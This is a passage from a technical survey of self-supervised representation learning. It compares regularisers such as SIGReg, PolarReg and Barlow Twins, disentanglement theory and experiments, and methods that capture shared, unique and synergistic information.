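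An X-shaped distribution shows what SIGReg adds to decorrelation. Let $z_1$ be a standard Gaussian, and let a coin toss decide whether $z_2$ equals $z_1$ or $-z_1$. Each coordinate is then Gaussian and their covariance is zero, so VICReg would not penalise them. But when the points are projected onto the diagonal, half of them land exactly on zero, which SIGReg detects. Balestriero and LeCun tested this in 1,024 dimensions, two of which formed such an X. Gradient descent on SIGReg turned the X into a Gaussian cloud, with only ten random directions per step. They also show that replacing SIGReg's test with one that checks only means and standard deviations gives VICReg in the limit of many directions.

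Balestriero and LeCun argue for the Gaussian target from later tasks, not from mutual information. Suppose we fit a linear model from the outputs to an unknown target, with the total variance of the outputs fixed. Unequal variances make the model's coefficients less certain overall. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1/1.5 + 1/0.5 = 2.67, compared with 2 when both variances are one. In ordinary least squares this does not worsen the predictions, because rescaling a coordinate only rescales its coefficient. But if the fit also penalises large coefficients, there is always a task for which unequal variances give a more biased estimate. For two kinds of nonlinear predictor, Balestriero and LeCun prove under regularity conditions that the isotropic Gaussian gives the least bias.

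An exactly Gaussian output would also guarantee mutual information. Suppose both views give standard Gaussian outputs with $K$ coordinates, and partners differ by a mean squared amount $m$ per coordinate. The uncertainty about $Z_1$ that remains given $Z_2$ is at most the entropy of the difference $Z_1-Z_2$, and no distribution with the same variance has more entropy than a Gaussian. Therefore

$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\ge\frac K2\log\frac1m.$$

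With 64 coordinates and $m=0.25$, this guarantees 64 bits, far above InfoNCE's ceiling for any practical batch size. The guarantee requires the distribution to be exactly Gaussian, which no finite sample can confirm, so it is consistent with the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved.

LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet in linear evaluation with a large vision transformer. Its training loss also predicted accuracy well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across training runs with different settings. This correlation does not rule out a problem that Robinson and colleagues found with InfoNCE, where encoders with a lower loss could be worse on some features. They used data with competing features and measured each feature separately, whereas Balestriero and LeCun measured accuracy on standard classification tasks.

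### Does the Gaussian regulariser work?

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the method and its target. They generated batches of 256 outputs with 64 coordinates, confined each batch to fewer dimensions, and adjusted the points to minimise SIGReg. At the usual 5% significance level, every 48-dimensional batch passed the test for Gaussianity, as did 90% of the 32-dimensional ones. Using more random directions did not help, but with a batch size of 1,024 the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

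The reason is sampling noise. If the outputs occupy $r$ of $d$ dimensions with the same total variance, the variance along a random direction is no longer always one. It fluctuates from direction to direction with a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

which is 0.010 for $d=64$ and $r=48$. Even for a true Gaussian, the variance measured from 256 points fluctuates by chance with a variance of about 2/256, or 0.008. The two are hard to tell apart, however many directions the test uses.

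These batches were optimised to fool the test, so they show what SIGReg permits rather than what training produces. But Das and Chaudhari also measured encoders during LeJEPA training and found that the participation ratio of the encoders' outputs stayed well below the number of coordinates.

Their other objection is that the two parts of the loss conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by an amount $D_i$, the alignment term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$. If two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4 and the available lengths are 1 and 2, this sum is 0.8 when the first image gets the greater length and 1.7 when the second does. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter vectors, so length depends on direction.

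Their replacement, PolarReg, handles length and direction separately. It matches the distribution of vector lengths to that of Gaussian vectors, and the distribution of inner products between the directions of different images to that of random directions. Inner products reveal collapse more clearly. For 256 directions confined to 48 dimensions, the average squared inner product between different images is at least 0.0170. For random directions in 64 dimensions, it averages 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001.

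On ImageNet100, accuracy was 78.92% with SIGReg, 79.98% with a preliminary version of PolarReg that also enforced independence between length and direction, and 81.00% without that requirement. On the full ImageNet, Das and Chaudhari report that PolarReg matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. The best results thus came from dropping part of the Gaussian target. Das and Chaudhari argue that the original case for that target covers only the worst possible task, and that natural tasks may benefit from unequal variances.

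### Comparing images instead of coordinates

Mishra, Ballester and Karatzas (2026), in *SMI*, also start from a Gaussian formula. If two variables are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information is

$$M(\rho)=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

Their method, Semantic Mutual Information, computes $\rho$ between the output vectors of two images, treating the coordinates as repeated measurements. It pushes $M$ towards one for two views of the same image and towards zero for different images. The formula holds under a *Gaussian copula*, meaning the two variables depend on each other as Gaussian variables would, whatever their individual distributions.

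Even under that assumption, $M$ differs from the quantity that InfoMax maximises, because it describes how two particular vectors vary together across their coordinates. The multi-view objective concerns how two representations vary together across the dataset. The target of one nat corresponds to a correlation of 0.93 or −0.93, since squaring removes the sign.

The method also has no direct penalty for duplicated coordinates. If an encoder outputs each coordinate twice, the correlation between any two output vectors stays the same, and so does the loss. Low-dimensional collapse, however, raises the loss, because many vectors cannot all be nearly uncorrelated in a few dimensions.

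The practical attraction is that the loss takes less computation. With 8,192 coordinates and batches of 256, Barlow Twins compares about 67 million pairs of coordinates, while a table of image pairs has about 66,000 entries. Mishra and colleagues report 71.41% accuracy after 300 passes through ImageNet, against 71.4% for Barlow Twins. On smaller datasets, with identical training settings for both methods, the gain over Barlow Twins was about one point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are hard to tell apart, accuracy was 75.03%, against 68.92%. The saving applies only to calculating the loss, and Ozsoy and colleagues found that running the encoder took most of the time in their own experiments.

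### Replacing the divergence with a distance

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This divergence depends only on probabilities, so an encoder can satisfy it by exaggerating one tiny difference between examples. Ozair and colleagues, in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replace it with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

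$$I_{\mathcal W}(X;Y)=\mathcal W\big(p(x,y),\,p(x)p(y)\big).$$

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are either both 0 or both $\delta$, with equal probability. Their mutual information is one bit for any $\delta$ above zero. To make them independent, half of the probability has to move a distance $\delta$, so the Wasserstein measure is $\delta/2$. A barely visible watermark would therefore count for much less than a large visible difference, even if it carried as much information.

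The Wasserstein distance also equals the largest gap a critic can produce between the average scores of true pairs and random pairs, if the score never changes faster than its input. Ozair and colleagues added this restriction to InfoNCE, so the method they tested keeps InfoNCE's ceiling of $\log K$. They enforced the restriction only approximately, by penalising steep gradients, and warned that this may not work well for complex tasks.

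Their main tests used images containing several handwritten characters from different alphabets. The partner of each image showed the next character in each alphabet, so each added character raised the mutual information. With 50,000 training pairs, InfoNCE represented one or two characters almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped sharply with three. Three characters have 55 × 52 × 48 = 137,280 combinations, more than the number of training pairs. The restricted version's accuracy fell more gradually. With nine characters (34.43 nats of mutual information), neither came close to perfect accuracy, though the restricted version remained better.

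It was also less sensitive to batch size and performed best with batches of 32. On photographs of faces split into left and right halves, it scored 0.87 at predicting attributes, while InfoNCE scored 0.85 with a fully connected network and 0.82 with a convolutional one.

These tests count every character or attribute as useful, so they measure how complete a representation is, not whether it leaves out nuisance information. The measure also requires choosing a distance between inputs in advance. Ozair and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which a large background can affect more than a small object does.

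### Duplicated coordinates and nuisance information

Constraints on shape discourage duplicated coordinates and collapse, but an encoder can satisfy them with nuisance information alone. In the animal example, each photograph has one of 256 equally likely watermarks. An encoder can write the watermark as eight coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and output nothing about the species. Every coordinate then has a mean of zero and a variance of one, no two are correlated, and both views give the same output. The Barlow Twins loss is therefore zero, as is the VICReg loss if $s=1$, and the CorInfoMax objective is at its maximum for vectors of that length.

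Adding coordinates does not immediately prevent this. The product of any group of these eight coordinates is also +1 or −1, and the products of different groups are uncorrelated. The watermark alone can therefore fill 255 coordinates without penalty, just as $z_1$ and its square can fill two.

A much wider output would help in this example. An encoder needs at least $K+1$ distinct outputs to have $K$ uncorrelated coordinates that all vary. The watermark and tint have only 4,096 combinations, so an encoder with the 8,192 coordinates of Barlow Twins could reach zero loss only by also keeping some information about the species. Real photographs can share far more nuisance information than this, so a wider output is not a general remedy.

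LeJEPA's Gaussian target does not remove the problem either. An encoder with one output can map either the hue in the dial photographs or the angle of the hand to a standard Gaussian variable. Both encoders match the target exactly and give the two views identical outputs.

Chen, Luo and Li tested prior matching directly, using sliced Wasserstein losses. Appending a few random bits spoiled the representation with these losses too. Like the standard spreading term, the sliced Wasserstein term levelled off after a few bits unless the batch was much larger. Das and Chaudhari's experiments suggest a similar limit for SIGReg, whose ability to detect collapse depended on the batch size.

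When Kauffmann and colleagues tested encoders on photographs of fish, Barlow Twins, which uses decorrelation, lost about twice as much accuracy as SimCLR once the presence of people no longer helped to identify the fish. Penalising correlated coordinates does not stop an encoder from representing a person who appears in both crops of a photograph.

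## Remedies that separate the underlying factors

Suppose an encoder encoded the species, tint and watermark of each animal photograph in three separate parts of its output. An engineer could then delete the part for the watermark and keep the part for the species. Such a representation is disentangled, and several remedies aim to produce one instead of trying to keep the watermark out during training. Researchers do not agree on a single definition of disentanglement, but the usual idea is that changing one underlying factor should change only one part of the representation.

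Mutual information does not favour such a code over the random numbering described earlier, and requiring statistically independent coordinates does not solve the problem either. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent factors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. The mixtures

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent standard Gaussians, yet each depends on both factors. An encoder that outputs the mixtures would match LeJEPA's Gaussian target just as exactly as one that outputs the factors themselves.

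### Why single examples are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem also arises for non-Gaussian factors. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. One such map converts each factor to a Gaussian, rotates the result and converts it back.

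Suppose a process $g$ turns the factors $z$ into images. A different process, which first undoes the mixing and then applies $g$, produces the same images from the mixed factors $f(z)$. A method that receives only the images cannot determine which description is true, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. Learning the true factors therefore requires assumptions about both the method and the data.

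Locatello and colleagues then tested existing methods in practice, training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images with known factors. All six methods were variational autoencoders with an added penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and they ran each one with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

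Choosing a good model without labels was also hard. A new run with the settings that scored best on one dataset and measure did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on that same dataset and measure. On a different dataset and measure, it did so 54.9% of the time.

These methods learn from single images without contrastive losses, and the theorem also concerns single observations. Pairs of views provide additional information because they show which factors stay similar between views.

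### Recovering the factors from pairs

Under some assumptions about the pairs, contrastive training can recover the factors up to a rotation. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, consider factors $z$ spread evenly over a sphere, with a partner $\tilde z$ drawn from

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}.$$

Partners are thus usually close together, and a larger $\kappa$ brings them closer. An unknown process turns each point into a different image. The proof has three steps.

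1. With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE measures the mismatch between the true distribution of partners and the one implied by the encoder's outputs.
2. A sufficiently flexible encoder can remove the mismatch. The inner products between its outputs are then proportional to those between the true factors.
3. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a change of scale, preserves inner products in this way.

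The two dial encoders, each of which minimises the loss while discarding one angle, do not contradict this theorem. The theorem requires the output to have as many dimensions as there are factors, and a single circle cannot represent two independent angles. It also assumes that partners differ slightly in every factor, whereas two views of a dial have exactly the same two angles.

This result is enough for linear evaluation because a linear classifier can undo a rotation, but each coordinate may still mix several factors. To separate them, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the sphere with a box and the inner product with a distance that depends on the axes. One such distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart by this measure, but rotating them by 45 degrees increases the distance to 1.41. If partners in the data vary according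 to the same distance, the encoder recovers each factor in its own coordinate, though the order, sign and scale of the coordinates may differ from those of the original factors.

In a simulation with ten factors and a random neural network as the unknown process, a linear model explained 99.42% of the variance in the factors when the assumptions held, and more than 98% when the distributions differed from those assumed. Recovery dropped sharply only when the factors varied less across the dataset than between partners, since partners then looked no more alike than random pairs.

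The next test used 250,000 rendered images of a teapot that varied in ten factors, such as position, rotation and colour. In the table, linear recovery is the share of variance that a linear model explains, and separate recovery measures how strongly single coordinates correlate with single factors.

| How partners differ | Space of encoder outputs | Linear recovery (%) | Separate recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
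| small Gaussian changes to the factors | box | 96.73 | 98.31 |
| small Gaussian changes to the factors | unbounded | 96.43 | 54.94 |
| small Gaussian changes to the factors | sphere | 65.74 | 42.44 |
| SimCLR's image augmentations | sphere | 45.51 | 46.34 |

The last row is the closest to ordinary contrastive learning and has the lowest linear recovery. In the other rows, the experimenters chose partners by their true factors, which are unknown for natural photographs.

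Video offers a partial substitute. Between neighbouring frames, most factors barely change while a few change a lot, so the sum of absolute differences is a suitable distance. On pedestrian outlines from frames about 0.05 seconds apart, a loss using that distance scored 77.1% on recovering the factors separately, compared with 58.3% for a loss that assumed Gaussian changes.

### Content and style

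A second theorem asks for less than the recovery of every factor. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into *content*, which the augmentations never change, and *style*, which they may change. The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style. The encoder $g$ has one output between 0 and 1 for each content factor, and training minimises

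$$\mathbb{E}\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two views. The first term rewards alignment and the second uniformity, as InfoNCE does with many negatives.

The best possible encoder aligns the views perfectly and spreads its outputs evenly. Its output cannot depend on style, because every style factor sometimes changes between views and the outputs would then differ. It must also keep all the content, because otherwise its outputs could not fill every dimension evenly. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the output is then an invertible function of the content, assuming continuous factors, unlimited data and a known number of content factors.

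The theorem separates content from style but not one content factor from another. If the augmentations randomise the tint of the animal photographs but leave the watermark unchanged, the watermark counts as content along with the species, and the two may be mixed.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, a nonlinear model using the representation explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. It explained only about 7% of the variance in style when the factors were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. The higher figure need not mean that the encoder kept style, since content alone then helps to predict it.

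Von Kügelgen and colleagues found a gap between theory and practice in experiments with rendered images. They built a dataset with seven classes of object and compared ordinary image augmentations with re-rendering the images after changing selected factors. The table gives classification accuracy for object class and the share of variance explained for the other factors.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
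|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| new rendering with other hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| new rendering with other positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

None of these changes alters the class, so by the theorem the encoder should always keep it. But with small crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue and nothing measurable about the object, and class accuracy was no better than guessing. When colour distortion was added, the encoder could no longer rely on the background hue, and accuracy rose to 100%.

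Several assumptions fail for ordinary augmentations. Cropping changes several factors together, and colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the original rendering process could not. The encoder may treat whatever stays constant under these changes as content. Training also uses finite data and may not reach the best solution.

The number of output dimensions also affects what an encoder learns. In the simulations, an encoder with too few dimensions learned a mixture of some of the content, and one with too many used the extra dimensions to encode style. Nobody knows the number of content factors in natural photographs, so an engineer cannot check whether an encoder has too few dimensions or too many. von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution in medical imaging, where the choice of augmentations determines what counts as content.

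### Non-negative outputs

Another way to stop an encoder from mixing its coordinates is to forbid negative outputs. Rotating every output vector by the same angle leaves all inner products unchanged, so the InfoNCE loss does not change either. But if two images have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which the constraint rules out because the second vector has a negative coordinate.

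Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, applied the non-negativity constraint to contrastive training. They showed that the resulting method is closely related to non-negative matrix factorisation, a classical method that describes data as sums of parts. In their experiments, each image activated fewer than 10% of the coordinates.

The accompanying theory assumes that every positive pair comes from one hidden class and that the two views are independent given that class. If the best representation has as many coordinates as there are hidden classes, each coordinate is proportional to the probability of one class. These classes may not be the ones a later task needs. In the animal example, the views are independent only given the species, tint and watermark together, so each combination of the three is a hidden class. There are 40,960 such classes, and no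 single coordinate stands for a species.

In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) found a further problem with features that many images share, such as a blue sky. Two views of a bird both show the sky, so training raises the sky coordinate to align them. A photograph of a plane may show a blue sky too, so training also lowers the coordinate to push the bird and the plane apart. In non-negative encoders trained on CIFAR-100, the coordinates that were active most often tended to have the most variable gradients and the least consistent meanings.

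BayesNCL, a method by Cui and colleagues, adds a small network that calculates a probability for each coordinate of an image's representation. The coordinate keeps its value if the probability exceeds one half and becomes zero otherwise. A penalty discourages the network from keeping too many coordinates. Cui and colleagues measured *semantic consistency*, which is high if each coordinate is active for images of only one labelled class.

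| Method | Consistency on CIFAR-100 (%) | Consistency on ImageNet100 (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard contrastive learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.31 |
| non-negative | 9.91 | 14.93 | 69.63 |
| BayesNCL | 22.02 | 36.14 | 70.44 |

The coordinates became much easier to interpret as classes, but linear-evaluation accuracy rose by less than a percentage point over the non-negative method. Training on ImageNet100 took 13% longer. With a larger ResNet-50 encoder, consistency roughly doubled but reached only 13.40%.

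Consistency is a narrow test of disentanglement because it rewards only the separation of classes. A coordinate that cleanly represented the colour of the sky would score badly. The gate also did not remove the background from the representation. A linear classifier could identify the background in Waterbirds with 93.38% accuracy with the gate and 93.33% without it.

The theory behind the gate depends on how common a feature is. If a feature is active in a proportion $\pi$ of images, the gate closes when

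$$\gamma\,\pi(1-\pi)<\lambda\log(1/\rho),$$

where $\gamma$ scales the benefit of the feature for matching views, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $\rho$ is the intended proportion of active coordinates. The left-hand side is equally small for a feature in 99% of images and for one in 1%, so the rule can discard rare, distinctive features as well as common ones. It is largest for a feature in half of all images. An encoder that wrote the watermark as eight on-off coordinates, each active half the time, would therefore get the greatest benefit from keeping them.

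### Splitting the estimate

The methods so far try to separate the factors in the representation. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, instead split the estimate of mutual information, so that one easy feature cannot use up the whole $\log K$ ceiling. From a view $x$ they make a less informative version $x'$, for instance by hiding part of the image. If $y$ is the other view, the chain rule gives

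$$I(x;y)=I(x';y)+I(x;y\mid x').$$

The second term is the information $x$ provides about $y$ beyond what $x'$ provides. Its matching task uses negatives that are plausible partners for $x'$, so the encoder must use information beyond $x'$ to find the correct one. Each term has its own ceiling of $\log K$.

In the animal example, let $x'$ be a patch that shows only the watermark, and let each game have 256 candidates. The first game can certify 7.17 bits. In the second, all candidates have the right watermark, so the encoder needs the tint and species, which provide up to 6.80 bits. The two games together certify 13.97 bits, while a single game with all three features certifies 7.99. For an encoder that already has the tint, learning the species adds 2.8 bits in the second game, compared with 0.05 in ordinary InfoNCE.

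This calculation requires knowing which patch isolates the watermark and drawing negatives from the distribution of $y$ given $x'$, which is usually unknown. Sordoni and colleagues tried three approximations. Two of the three change how the negatives are obtained or used. One reweights ordinary negatives, but in their simulations its estimates varied too much to train a good critic. The other uses a generative model to produce the negatives.

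The third, used for images, starts from the critic for $x'$ and trains a second critic to add what the first one misses. It learned the right critic in the simulations, but it maximises a bound on the total mutual information, not on the conditional term. The method therefore needs more critics and further approximations to gain its extra capacity.

On images, the method, called DEMI, maximises the information under both ways of splitting it between $x$ and $x'$. The table compares DEMI with a contrastive baseline and with a version that uses $x'$ only as an extra view.

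| Training | ImageNet100 (%) | ImageNet (%) | Car models (%) | Bird species (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two views | 74.9 | 70.1 | 48.1 | 41.7 |
| extra view, ordinary loss | 77.2 | 70.2 | 49.2 | 42.1 |
| extra view, DEMI | 78.6 | 70.8 | 51.8 | 43.6 |

On ImageNet100, the extra view alone accounted for 2.3 points of the 3.7-point gain. The conditional terms mattered more for distinguishing car models and bird species, which depends on detail. This fits the idea that the encoder learned features beyond the easiest ones, although nobody measured which features it gained.

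### Shared, unique and synergistic information

With two views and a target, information about the target can come from either view, from one view only, or from the combination. *Partial information decomposition* gives each case its own term. For sources $S_1$ and $S_2$ and a target $T$,

$$I(S_1,S_2;T)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

$R$ is the shared information, which each source provides on its own. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to each source, such as the shape of the tag, which only the front photograph shows. $S$ is *synergistic* information, which neither source provides alone.

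The standard example of synergy is XOR ("exclusive or"). The target $T$ is 1 if two fair coin tosses, $S_1$ and $S_2$, differ and 0 if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the target at even odds, so $I(S_1;T)=I(S_2;T)=0$, but seeing both determines it, so $I(S_1,S_2;T)=1$ bit, all of it synergistic. Sarcasm can work similarly when the mismatch between the words and the tone of voice reveals it but neither does alone.

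Contrastive learning between the two coins learns nothing, because they are independent and so their mutual information is zero. *UrbanFusion* (2025), which combines several kinds of data about places, describes InfoNCE as blind to both unique and synergistic information for this reason. Keeping both coins in the representation is not always enough either, because a linear classifier that receives the two bits as separate coordinates can get at most three of the four combinations right.

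The decomposition is hard to measure in general because it has four unknown terms, while the ordinary mutual informations $I(S_1,S_2;T)$, $I(S_1;T)=R+U_1$ and $I(S_2;T)=R+U_2$ give only three equations. Researchers therefore also have to choose a definition of shared information. The coins are an exception, because the zeros leave only one possible answer if no term is negative.

### Methods that keep more than the shared part

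*Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023), by Liang and colleagues, proves that standard contrastive learning is suboptimal for tasks that need view-specific information. Its method, FactorCL, learns separate representations of shared and view-specific information. To decide without labels which view-specific information matters, it assumes that augmentations preserve whatever the task needs, another assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

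*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) combines the different kinds of input into one representation, then aligns two augmented versions of it. If both versions contain both coins, they also share the XOR, so the objective includes synergistic information. An augmentation that hid one of the coins would remove that information. The paper reports the best results to date on seven multimodal tasks.

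*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (Choi and Kwak, 2026) argues that contrastive learning keeps too little information and InfoMax too much. It models each input as a shared factor plus a unique one and states that the mutual information between the inputs equals the entropy of the shared factor. Its independence conditions are slightly too weak to guarantee this. If the unique factors are independent fair bits and the shared factor is their XOR, all three are pairwise independent, as required, but each input determines the other. The inputs then share 2 bits of mutual information, while the shared factor has only 1 bit of entropy. Assuming that all three factors are jointly independent repairs the proof.

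S3 splits the encoder into many small networks called experts. The first stage trains the experts without labels. The second freezes them and uses labels to train a router, which picks the experts for each input. The third skips the experts with the lowest routing scores. Experiments compared S3 with other methods at recognising sentiment (MOSEI and MOSI), humour (UR-FUNNY) and sarcasm (MUStARD) in recordings of people speaking. DisentangledSSL, an earlier method, learns separate shared and unique representations.

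| Method | MOSEI (%) | MOSI (%) | UR-FUNNY (%) | MUStARD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.87 | 64.24 | 62.73 | 56.04 |
| FactorCL, better of two versions | 74.61 | 62.97 | 63.29 | 56.76 |
| DisentangledSSL | 77.45 | 65.16 | 64.24 | 61.60 |
| S3, first stage only | 75.78 | 63.56 | 63.61 | 58.70 |
| S3, all three stages | 77.95 | 66.13 | 64.87 | 62.56 |

FactorCL scored below CLIP on both sentiment datasets, although in theory it should keep more of the information a task may need. S3 scored highest on all four datasets, but only after its router had used the labels. Before that, it too scored below CLIP on sentiment. S3's final scores are the best of nine pruning levels, and the best level differed between datasets. On sarcasm, scores varied by several points between runs, more than most of the differences between methods.

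Synergy between two views of the same image is harder to define. In *More Synergy, Less Redundancy*, Mohamadi, Doretto and Adjeroh (2023) argue that Barlow Twins removes useful synergy when it pushes the correlations between different coordinates to zero. They first trained it as usual, then continued with a loss that pulled each correlation towards the average value it had after the first phase. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.2% to 76.1%. With much heavier augmentation, the accuracy of standard Barlow Twins fell to 61.9%, while the modified version reached 76.5%.

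The gains are large, but the evidence that synergy caused them is weak. Mohamadi and colleagues inferred synergy from accuracy rather than measuring it. In another version, they pulled the correlations towards random numbers, which contain no information about synergy in the images, and accuracy still rose to 75.4%. The XOR example also counts against the explanation. The two coins and their XOR are pairwise uncorrelated, so Barlow Twins would not penalise an encoder for giving each its own coordinate.

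### Whether separation helps later tasks

People often expect disentangled representations to need fewer labels and to be more robust. Locatello and colleagues tested the first claim by dividing each model's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have better ratios. Accuracy itself correlated with most of the scores on some datasets, but the scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the result does not rule out a benefit from better disentanglement.

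*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the same study, reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

Work on graphs is more favourable to separating factors. *Contrastive Disentangled Learning on Graph for Node Classification* (2023) attributes the weak results of earlier graph methods partly to entangled factors. Disentangled contrastive learning on graphs, which Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each graph a representation divided by factor. According to *Graph Contrastive Learning with Cross-view Reconstruction* (2022), training then contrasts these factorised representations instead of whole vectors.

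*Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning* (2024) applies a similar idea to a method that reconstructs hidden parts of a graph. Its gains over the ordinary version were larger where the learned factors overlapped less. This is a correlation across datasets and methods, so easier datasets could explain both the lower overlap and the larger gains. The method also has difficulty with very large graphs.

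Robustness depends on the classifier trained on the encoder's output as well as on the encoder. Suppose an encoder for tissue slides represents stain and disease in separate coordinates, and one hospital supplied most of the cancer cases in the training data. A classifier trained on those data can still use the stain coordinate to predict cancer, and will fail at other hospitals if it does. Separation makes the stain easy to delete, but only for someone who knows which coordinate contains it and that the later task does not need it.
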